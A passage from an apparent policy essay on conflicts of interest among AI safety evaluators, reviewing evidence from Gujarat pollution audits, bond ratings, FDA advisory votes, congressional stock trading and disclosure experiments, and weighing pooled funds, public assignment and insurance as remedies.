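Transluce has negotiated a partial remedy. OpenAI decides whether to give Transluce more access when it asks, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A contract could go further and guarantee access for, say, two years unless the evaluator breached security. The lab could still decline to renew it, so the pressure on the evaluator would return as the end date approached.

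### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The regulator could fine or shut down a plant that broke the limits, so plants had a strong reason to want low readings.

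Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other half, they changed several things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant. The fee was higher than plants typically paid.
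- Technical staff from engineering colleges revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. These repeat measurements are called *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors, to check how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59% did, so the audits missed most of the plants that were breaking the limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

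Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report, made the biggest cuts. In 2015 the regulator introduced random assignment across the state.

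The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treatment group got randomly assigned auditors, the central pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but it applied to the whole treatment group, so no random comparison isolates its effect either. Fear of back-checks alone might have made auditors honest, even if plants had kept paying them. If so, a pooled fund for AI evaluators with no back-checks would achieve much less than the Gujarat results suggest.

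AI evaluation also differs from factory auditing in ways that make the size of the effect in Gujarat a poor guide. An engineer can measure the same chimney again a week later and compare the two numbers. Evaluators can likewise rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, but no instrument measures whether the overall risk is "low". METR and its peers also publish their methods and care about their reputations, so there is no reason to think they falsify results on anything like the scale that Gujarat's auditors did. Routine AI tests are the closest match to factory readings, because a second team could repeat a random tenth of them.

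### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Then agencies began to charge the borrowers instead, partly because investors could easily copy ratings without paying. AI safety reports have a similar problem, since most are free to read and few readers would pay for them.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two largest rating agencies, which switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times. In the early 1970s, when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's charged investors, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings on average. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched in 1974. Its ratings rose specifically for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where one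 would expect a conflict of interest to matter most. This pattern is hard to explain without the fees, although the study isn't a randomised experiment.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 bundles of debt of the kind that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. One leading agency often adjusted its own model's results upwards, so that more of each bundle earned the top rating. Bundles with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. This fits the worry about fees, but it is weaker evidence than the 1970s comparison because no agency paid by investors rated the same bundles.

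Competition did not solve the problem. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted default less well. Issuers who disliked a rating from one of the older agencies could go to Fitch instead.

The result matters for AI because several recent bills rely on competition between private certifiers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state licenses "independent verification organizations" and developers typically choose and pay one. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five. If labs can pick freely among the approved organizations,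 they can choose their evaluator as bond issuers chose their rating agency.

### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion, similar to what large listed companies pay their auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set eligibility rules and rotate evaluators after a fixed period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

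Pooling labs' payments in a shared fund makes each evaluator less dependent on any one lab. If five labs contribute equally and one withdraws in protest, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator funded only by that lab would lose all of it. Assigning evaluators at random would also stop labs from picking lenient ones, but the fund's managers would have to refuse requests for an evaluator that a lab called more suitable.

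The fund's obvious weakness is that the labs could leave it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, should convene the founders and provide the first money. Fund managers who depend on yearly contributions may avoid evaluators whom the contributors dislike, which would move the conflict from the evaluator to the fund. A compulsory levy would prevent this. US law already requires listed companies to pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors.

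A fund also can't guarantee the access Koivula and Tlaie want for evaluators. A company could pay its contribution and still refuse to admit the team or show it the relevant model. The fund wouldn't address conflicts from philanthropists who own AI shares either, unless it grew large enough for evaluators to stop taking their money.

### Assignment by a public body

A government agency could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each lab, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. Labs would still pay, through a fee or a levy, but they couldn't choose their evaluator. If the agency had legal powers, it could also require labs to give the evaluator access, which neither a voluntary fund nor a private contract can do.

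Random assignment works best with a long list of interchangeable auditors. AI has only a handful of evaluators, with different skills, and an agency that drew lots might send specialists in model deception to test for biological risks. It could draw lots within each specialism, but some specialisms would have only two or three evaluators. The agency would also have to exclude evaluators with ties to the lab, which would shorten the list further.

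In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose them. The final law asked the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC reported in 2012 and never set up the system. A proposal that threatens an industry's control over its own evaluators is likely to be delayed and dropped in the same way.

Assigning evaluators to labs does not guarantee strictness either. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, on a fixed schedule the banks did not control. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. Who employs the examiner evidently matters even when the bank has no choice, and an AI agency could easily be lenient if its political leaders wanted the industry to grow. The officials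 running the list would need their own conflict-of-interest rules.

### Compulsory liability insurance

LawAI prefers requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a lab's risk has to pay the claims out of its own capital, so it has a reason to hire strict evaluators. A certifier paid by the lab loses a customer if it is too strict, but leniency may only do some damage to its reputation.

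The idea has a precedent. According to Koivula and Tlaie, a steam boiler explosion killed a person at a German brewery in 1865, and more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, the inspection system that now covers cars and medical devices.

Boilers exploded often enough, and did little enough damage each time, for an insurer to estimate the cost. AI disasters may be rare and enormous. Suppose a lab has $10 billion of cover and a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is

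$10 billion × 0.01 = $100 million a year,

while the expected harm to the public is $1 billion. An insurer that looked only at its own losses would have no reason to demand more than $100 million of precautions. A single fault that several labs shared could also produce many claims at once and bankrupt the insurer, in which case even the $10 billion might not be there.

Governments could step in above the limit, as the United States did for nuclear power. Operators there must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but federal law caps their total liability. The cap made reactors insurable, but it also means no insurer bears the full cost of the worst accidents.

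Insurance also depends on liability law, because an insurer pays out little after a disaster if the victims can't sue successfully. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have let developers earn protection from such lawsuits by meeting a private body's standards, and Connecticut's pilot gives certified companies some help in court. The more protection a certificate provides, the less an insurer pays out and the less reason it has to pay for a strict evaluation.

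## Does a financial stake change expert judgement?

Pooled funds and insurance change who pays an evaluator, but not which shares she owns. People who want to ban her from owning those shares and people who would accept disclosure instead disagree partly about how much the shares would affect her conclusions. Researchers have looked for such effects in experiments, in the votes of experts who advise on drugs, and in roll-call votes in the US Congress.

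### Experiments on unconscious bias

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses "moral seduction" to describe how conflicts of interest can compromise professionals without their noticing. One way to test this is to give people a reason to favour one side, then pay them for accurate private judgements and see whether the bias goes away.

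In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether a financial stake changes judgement, using 112 people recruited through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly, then privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors.

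In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, while the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The agents now earned more for accuracy than for loyalty, so they had probably come to believe their own sales talk. They also underestimated how much their role had biased them. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

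The researchers paid some agents a flat $9, gave others a share of their client's result, and let the clients of a third group award a bonus afterwards. How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their bias. Working for one side was enough to bias even the agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price. The study is therefore not good evidence for banning stakes.

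The experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. It had only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of role and pay, and an agent on performance pay would have earned around $10 on a typical deal. The results are a poor guide to how someone with $2 million of stock would behave.

A further experiment with 112 people produced the same bias when every agent received a flat fee. Sellers' agents privately estimated $16.5 million and buyers' agents $11.3 million. Whether agents had chatted with their clients or never met them made no significant difference. The replication is useful, although the same researchers ran it with similar volunteers. Agents in both experiments may also have repeated their public figures in private just to be consistent. Moore and his co-authors reply that working professionals would feel at least as much pressure to be consistent.

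One experiment tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for an outside investor. Many had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced auditor, and the consent form mentioned bias, so they had good reason to be careful. But none of them risked a lawsuit or the loss of a client over their answers.

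### Drug advisers with ties to drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on whether drugs are safe and effective, though it makes the final decision. Many panel members have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them. Researchers can therefore compare how members with and without these ties voted on the same drug.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting member or consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of them. The researchers could analyse votes at 76 meetings about specific drugs. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud et al., 2009), a study done under contract to the FDA, extended the analysis to 172 meetings, including some on medical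 devices and biological products.

The table shows how likely members with each kind of tie were to vote for the product, relative to members without that tie. A figure of 1.10 means they were 10% more likely to do so. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a result is statistically significant if its range excludes 1.

| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
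|---|---|---|
| To the product's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

The clearest result in the first study was that advisers with ties to a drug's competitors were more likely to support the drug. This is strange, because its approval would presumably hurt the companies that paid them. Lurie and colleagues suggest that financial ties may simply identify people sympathetic to the industry. They also point out that their estimate for ties to the drug's own maker rests on only 11 meetings, and that the FDA may have screened out the worst of those conflicts beforehand.

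The FDA drew the opposite conclusion, that advisers tended to vote against their financial interests. In the larger sample, all three figures moved closer to 1 and none was statistically significant, though a second test still found that advisers with ties to competitors were unusually favourable. Both teams had interests of their own. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, and the FDA was paying Ackerley's team, so the similarity of their numbers is reassuring.

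*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with financial ties only to the drug's maker had 49% higher odds of voting in its favour than advisers with no ties. If an adviser with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, an adviser with ties only to the maker would have a 60% chance. Advisers with ties to both the maker and its rivals did not differ significantly from those with none.

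The effect was much larger for advisers who sat on advisory boards only for the drug's maker. Their odds of voting favourably were about five times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports a talk in which Kanter gave a similar figure and also applied it to people with an ownership stake.

These estimates are imprecise. The fivefold figure is compatible with anything from about 1.6 to 15, based on the reported p-values, and the difference between advisers with ties to one company and those with ties to several could be due to chance. Selection is also a problem, because companies presumably invite doctors who already think well of their drugs to join their advisory boards. An adviser's favourable vote may therefore reflect an opinion she already held rather than the effect of the financial tie.

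The same problem affects the public speakers at these meetings. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence about voting members, but speakers with financial ties consistently had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie's team counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting, and companies are unlikely to pay for critics to attend.

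### Why ties to rivals may offset one another

Suppose an adviser owns $20,000 of shares in a company seeking approval for a drug and $20,000 in its main rival. Approval would raise the first company's share price by 10% and lower the second's by 6%. She would gain

$2,000 − $1,200 = $800,

compared with $2,000 if she owned only the first company's shares. Consulting for several companies could have a similar effect, because someone with five clients can afford to annoy one of them. However, experts whom several companies want to hire may also differ from other experts in ways that have nothing to do with money.

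When an AI evaluator owns shares in several labs, whether gains on some offset losses on others depends on what she finds. A fault in one lab's model may help a rival, so if she owns shares in both, she could lose on one and gain on the other. But a finding that all frontier models are dangerous could lower both share prices. If both fell by 10%, she would lose $4,000 on holdings worth $40,000. Owning shares in several labs therefore balances the incentives of someone testing one model more than those of a legislator voting on industry-wide rules.

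### Members of Congress

Members of Congress must disclose their shareholdings, and their votes are public. *The Private Interests of Public Officials* (Peterson and Grose, 2020) studied five House votes that affected particular companies. It compared members who owned no shares in those companies with members whose holdings were one standard deviation above the mean, after allowing for party, ideology, campaign donations and the make-up of the district.

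| House vote | Shares in | Increase in chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deregulation, 1999 | Citi or Travelers | 1.1 percentage points |
| Derivatives deregulation, 2000 | Five large banks | No significant effect |
| Bank bailout, first vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 percentage points |
| Bank bailout, second vote, 2008 | Failed or restructured financial firms | 5 percentage points |
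| Car industry bailout, 2008 | General Motors or Ford | 8 percentage points |

The pattern fits self-interest, but most of the evidence is weak. Based on the coefficients and standard errors that Peterson and Grose report, only the car bailout result is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. They also chose votes on which the parties were mostly not polarised, so shareholdings probably matter less on an ordinary party-line vote. They cite a 1983 study by Welch and Peters that found no direct link between members' agricultural holdings and their votes on farming.

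*The role of stock ownership by US Members of Congress* (Tahoun, 2014) looked at favours between members and companies rather than votes. Members owned more stock in companies that contributed to their campaigns than in companies that did not, and companies where the link between ownership and contributions was stronger won more government contracts. When members sold their shares, the companies stopped contributing to them and lost future contracts. This suggests that owning shares helps sustain a mutually profitable relationship. But a member might also sell because the relationship was already deteriorating, in which case the sale did not cause it to end.

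### Do shares cause votes?

A member of Congress who believes that banks are vital to the economy may buy bank shares and vote to rescue banks, without the shares affecting the vote. Similarly, a member from a car-making district might own Ford shares out of local loyalty and support a bailout because voters' jobs depend on it. Peterson and Grose found almost no correlation between members' holdings and local employment in the relevant industry, which makes the second explanation less likely. They still warn that the shares were not randomly assigned.

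Tahoun and van Lent (2016), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, went furthest in trying to separate money from belief. They studied the 2008 bank bailout and estimated that House members were almost 60% more likely to support it if the crisis had affected their personal wealth. They then ran several checks:

- **Former investors.** Members who had once owned financial shares but no longer did were no more likely than others to support the bailout. If belief in banks explained the votes, former investors should have leaned the same way as current ones.
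- **Unrelated votes.** Owning financial shares predicted votes that could affect a member's wealth but not other votes in the same Congress.
- **Spouses' pensions.** Returns on a spouse's pension plan in 2008 were strongly associated with the member's vote, although a member's opinion of banks could hardly have determined those returns.
- **Matched pairs.** Investors were more likely to support the bailout than non-investors of the same party with similar ideology, donations and voter opposition.

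Together these checks make a purely ideological explanation harder to believe, but none of them rules it out. People who sold their bank shares before the crisis may have done so because they had lost faith in banks. A member whose spouse's pension had just collapsed may also have learned how serious the crisis was, and voted for the bailout for that reason. Tahoun and van Lent say that their data cannot fully separate beliefs from holdings. An earlier version of their paper found the link in the House but not in the Senate.

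Other evidence suggests that investors learn from what they own. Amiram, Chircop and Kröchert, in *Do Financial Investment Decisions Affect Individuals’ Non-Financial Decisions?*, followed 944 members of Congress from 2004 to 2014. After members first bought shares in listed companies, they broke with their party more often in votes on how government agencies should operate. Members who owned shares in companies hit by natural disasters did the same in votes on housing. These votes were unlikely to make the members richer, so the researchers think the members learned something from following their investments.

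If so, shares can change a person's opinions without appealing to greed, and selling them would not make the person forget what they had learned. The study has its own weakness, because breaking with the party more often is only an indirect sign of learning.

### Biased views, changed decisions and worse decisions

Evidence that a stake changed one person's view does not show that it changed a group's decision or made the decision worse, though people on both sides of the argument often treat it as if it did. A typical FDA panel in Lurie's data had 13 voters, and about 23% of participants in meetings on specific products had a conflict, which would be three people on a panel of that size. Suppose each of the 13 would have a 50% chance of voting yes without any ties. If ties to the drug's maker raise that chance to 60% for three of them, the chance of a majority in favour rises from 50% to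 about 57%. But if everyone starts with an 80% chance of voting yes, a majority is more than 99% likely even without the ties.

Removing everyone with a conflict would not have reversed the outcome of any meeting in Lurie's study. In the larger sample, it would have changed seven of 139 outcomes. Six of those changes would only have created or broken a tie, and one would have turned a clear vote in favour into a clear vote against.

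One exception is a 2005 panel on three painkillers, which met outside the period of Lurie's study. Members who had consulted for the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the consultants' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Conflicts that have small effects on average might therefore still decide the outcome of an occasional meeting.

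The effects that Peterson and Grose estimate for Congress would not have changed the result of the second vote on the bank bailout, which passed 263 to 171. Even if all 434 members who voted had owned enough shares to make them five percentage points more likely to vote yes, the bill would have lost about 22 votes without that effect and still passed.

It is harder to establish whether stakes make decisions worse. The FDA studies compare votes with other votes, not with which drugs later harmed patients. A conflicted expert may also know the most about a drug, so a panel without her could be less biased and still make more mistakes. Before the vote on the bank bailout, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned congressional leaders that without action "we may not have an economy on Monday". If he was right, members who voted yes to protect their own savings also helped the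 country. The valuation experiments come closest to measuring accuracy, but they measured it against the opinion of eight professors.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

The experimental evidence applies best to judgements with no clear right answer. Moore's team deliberately gave the auditors cases that accounting rules did not settle, and AI evaluators have far fewer rules than auditors do.

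The flat-fee result suggests that a safety researcher paid only in cash would still lean towards her employer, which weakens the case for banning equity. It is also a reason to worry about embedded evaluators who own no shares but spend months working alongside a lab's staff. However, the agents in the experiment were supposed to advise one side before giving a neutral opinion. An evaluator whose only job is to find faults may be less susceptible to this bias.

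The effect sizes in these studies should not be applied to AI. Ackerley and colleagues recorded 246 investments among FDA advisers, and only two were known to exceed $100,000. The FDA generally excluded advisers with more than that in an affected company. Early employees of frontier labs may hold a hundred times that amount. Larger stakes probably cause more bias, but none of these studies measured how quickly bias grows with the size of the stake.

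FDA panels also have safeguards that most AI evaluations lack. Each panel has about 13 members, the votes are public, and anyone can read the transcript. A handful of people may write an AI safety report from evidence that outsiders cannot see, so a single biased author could have much more influence than a biased panel member.

Later events also reveal some experts' errors more clearly than others'. An auditor who approves false accounts may be exposed when the company collapses. But suppose an AI evaluator puts the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1%, when an unbiased colleague would have said 10%. A year without an accident would be 99% likely if the evaluator was right and 90% likely if the colleague was, so an uneventful year would barely help anyone judge which estimate was right.

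The evidence on legislators is most relevant to members of Congress who vote on AI bills, because it covers the same institution and similar holdings. It is less useful for judging a METR researcher, who has no party or constituents and whose main task is technical.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would randomly assign stakes to people who evaluate AI. Researchers could train 20 small models, plant a hidden fault in half of them, and give 40 evaluators the same ambiguous test results for each model. They would randomly choose half of the models for each evaluator and offer her a bonus for each one later declared safe. She would receive a flat fee for the others. She would first give a private estimate, with a reward for accuracy, and then write a public verdict.

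Because the researchers would know which models were faulty, they could see whether the bonus changed an evaluator's private view and whether it made her less accurate. They could also compare the effect of money with that of loyalty by telling half of the evaluators that they worked for the developer and the other half that they worked for an insurer.

Forty evaluators judging 20 models each would produce 800 verdicts. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of models declared safe takes roughly 390 verdicts with the bonus and 390 without, so 800 would be just enough. If the same evaluators worked in panels of five, they would produce only 160 verdicts, enough to detect a change of about 20 percentage points but not one of 10.

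No research budget would cover bonuses of $2 million each, but a lab could test stakes of that size by changing how it pays new safety staff. With their consent, it could randomly assign each person either company stock or an index fund of equal value. An outside researcher would collect their private risk estimates over several years without showing managers individual answers. If the stockholders consistently rated the same models as safer than the index-fund group did, it would be difficult to attribute the difference to ideology or selection, because the lab had assigned the stock at random.

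## Does disclosure deter or correct biased conduct?

Disclosure leaves a financial stake in place, so it helps only if it changes how somebody behaves. An official might decide not to make a trade if she knows the public will see it. Readers who learn that an expert owns shares might discount her advice by the right amount. The main evidence on deterrence comes from a 2012 law that made American officials report their share trades. The evidence on correction comes mostly from experiments, the best known of which used jars of coins.

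### The STOCK Act

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act confirmed that insider trading law applies to members of Congress and their staff. It also required officials to report trades within weeks instead of once a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials*, this rule covers everyone in the legislative and executive branches who must file a public financial disclosure under a 1978 ethics law. They must report trades worth more than $1,000 in shares, bonds and other securities, but not trades in mutual funds.

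An official must report a trade within 30 days of learning of it, and no later than 45 days after the trade. If a broker buys shares for a senator on July 1 and tells her on July 10, she must report by August 9. If he doesn't tell her until August 10, she must report by August 15. Company executives who trade their own company's shares must report within two business days.

The fee for filing a periodic transaction report late is $200. Agencies can waive it in "extraordinary circumstances" and grant extensions of up to 90 days, according to the Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Summary of Periodic Transaction Report Requirements*. A well-timed trade can earn far more than $200. Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2020) found in *Relief Rally* that shares senators sold after a January 2020 briefing on COVID-19 underperformed the market by 9%, while shares they bought in the same period underperformed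 by only 3%. At that 9% rate, a senator who sold $100,000 of shares would be $9,000 better off relative to the market, or 45 times the late fee. Insider trading can bring much heavier penalties, but prosecutors have to prove it.

In April 2013, a year after passing the law, Congress weakened it by repealing the requirement to publish congressional staff members' reports online. The repeal passed by unanimous consent, a fast-track procedure. Staff still have to file reports, but the public can't read them online, even though the aides who draft a bill may know as much about it as the members who vote on it. Members' reports stayed online, and members can still file them on paper.

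Song, Hutton and Shu found in *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades* that members of Congress disclosed 13% of their trades after the 45-day limit. Politicians running for re-election also tended not to disclose profitable trades before Election Day. For example, Representative Mike Garcia sold Boeing shares in 2020, weeks before his committee released a highly critical report on the company, and disclosed the sale only after winning re-election by 333 votes. Politicians evidently worry about what voters will think of their trades, but some responded by delaying disclosure.

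Others file reports that are hard to read. *Unreadable Political Trades* finds that people connected through unreadable filings are more likely to co-sponsor a bill soon afterwards. Enforcement is rare, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). The bill would fine members who broke its trading rules at least $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever was greater, and take their gains.

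### Do members of Congress beat the market?

If members were using inside information and the Act deterred them, their trades should have become less profitable after 2012. Economists disagree about whether the trades were unusually profitable in the first place.

Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues started the argument in 2004 with a study of senators' trades between 1993 and 1998. They built a portfolio that copied the senators' purchases and gave larger trades more weight. The portfolio returned 31.1% a year while the market returned 21.3%, according to *Congressional Insider Trading*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Later papers usually put the senators' advantage at about 12% a year. In 2011 the same team reported an advantage of about 6% a year for members of the House.

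Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found the opposite in 2013. They reconstructed the actual portfolios of members of Congress from 2004 to 2008 and found that the average portfolio returned 2–3% a year less than a passive investment. They also noted that the 12% figure depended on how Ziobrowski's team weighted the trades. Other reasonable weightings gave no significant advantage.

Karadas (2019), in *Trading on Private Information*, found that between 2004 and 2010 the shares powerful Republicans bought outperformed those they sold by more than 35% a year, assuming each position was held for a week. This advantage disappeared after the Act. But 35% a year is only about 0.6% a week, so a few lucky weeks could explain much of the advantage.

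Studies of the years after the Act have mostly found that members of Congress were mediocre investors. Belmont and colleagues examined 4,378 purchases and 3,881 sales by senators between 2012 and March 2020. Six months after a purchase, the shares had done slightly worse than those of similar companies. Senators did no better in industries that their committees oversaw, although only 6.5% of their trades were in such industries. *Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) extended the analysis to both chambers and to 2023, and found that members at best matched the market. Their positions followed professional analysts' recommendations, and their timing followed the mood of small investors on social media.

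Congressional leaders may be an exception. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, compared members who became leaders, such as the Speaker or a party whip, with similar members who did not. The future leaders invested no better than the others before their promotion, but outperformed them by 47 percentage points a year afterwards. The gains were larger when the leader's party controlled the chamber, and leaders tended to sell shares before regulators acted against the company.

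| Study | Who and when | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) | Senators, 1993–1998 | Copy the trades, weighted by size | About 12% a year above the market |
| Ziobrowski and colleagues (2011) | House members, 1985–2001 | Copy the trades | About 6% a year above the market |
| Eggers and Hainmueller (2013) | Members of Congress, 2004–2008 | Reconstruct whole portfolios | 2–3% a year below a passive portfolio |
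| Karadas | Powerful Republicans, 2004–2010 | Purchases minus sales, held for a week | Over 35% a year; gone after the Act |
| Belmont and colleagues | Senators, 2012–March 2020 | Compare each share with similar companies | Purchases 0.17% behind after six months |
| Chen and Sacerdote | All members and their families, 2012–2023 | Compare portfolios with the market | At or below the market |
| Wei and Zhou | Leaders, mid-1990s to 2021 | Compare with similar members, before and after promotion | 47 points a year ahead after promotion |

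Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a member has $5 million of inherited shares that lag the market by 2%, and buys $50,000 of another share that beats it by 40%. A study that copies her trades will find that she beat the market by 40%. A study of her whole portfolio will find that she trailed it by 1.6%, because relative to the market she lost $100,000 on the inherited shares and gained only $20,000 on the new one. The second study describes her wealth correctly but could miss a trade made on inside information. Weighting trades by size is also partly guesswork, because officials report values only in ranges such as $1,001 to $15,000.

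Averages can also hide a few people with a large advantage. If five leaders beat their colleagues by 47 points and 195 other members have no advantage at all, the average across all 200 rises by only

47 × 5 ÷ 200 ≈ 1.2 points,

which is easy to miss in noisy data. Chen and Sacerdote could therefore be right about Congress as a whole, and Wei and Zhou right about its leaders. But the result for leaders rests on very few people. In their own summary, *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025), Wei and Zhou acknowledge that only 20 leaders traded both before and after their promotion. A handful of very successful shares could have a large effect on the average.

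### Did the Act change anything?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the Act. Eggers and Hainmueller found no advantage in the years before it, so poor returns afterwards do not show that it worked. Karadas compared returns before and after, but had no comparison group of similar investors unaffected by the Act. The powerful Republicans' advantage could have faded for other reasons, such as the end of the financial crisis. Wei and Zhou's comparison is better designed, but it measures the effect of promotion on a member's returns, not the effect of the Act.

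Senators traded much less after the Act. According to a count that Belmont and colleagues cite, they made 7,582 transactions in 2010 and 2,475 in 2015, a fall of 67%. This is the best sign that the law deterred anyone. However, 2010 was an unusually busy year, and bad publicity about congressional trading might have persuaded senators to switch to funds even without a new law.

The Act also clarified the ban on insider trading at the same time as it sped up disclosure. If trades did become less profitable, members may have feared prosecution more than publicity. Researchers also can study only the trades that officials report, which is a serious problem because officials might hide the profitable ones.

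Most members of Congress may have done little insider trading for disclosure to deter. Leaders are more worrying because they have the best information and presumably attract the most scrutiny. Wei and Zhou conclude that disclosure has not eliminated leaders' advantage, and recommend considering a ban on individual shares or much tighter limits on leaders' trading.

### The jars of coins

Even if disclosure deters nobody, it might help readers correct for bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with 147 students. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the fullest account.

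Some students acted as estimators and guessed how much money was in each of six jars, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Other students acted as advisers. They could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read before guessing.

Estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were more than $5 out. The researchers paid one group of advisers in the same way, so both sides wanted an accurate guess. The other advisers earned more the higher the estimator guessed, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. With half of these conflicted advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the advice explaining how the adviser was paid.

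| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

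Disclosure made the conflicted advisers exaggerate by another $4. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, so their guesses ended up further from the truth. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt disclosure gave them permission to be selfish, or because they expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate.

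The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered because some people discounted the advice far too much and others far too little. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value. The increase in estimators' errors was easily statistically significant, but the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

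A second experiment fixed some of these problems. In it, 261 people advised on or guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, and each estimator kept the same adviser. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 on average when their pay was undisclosed, and $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000. Estimators who received the disclosure earned over a third less per house, and this time the difference was significant.

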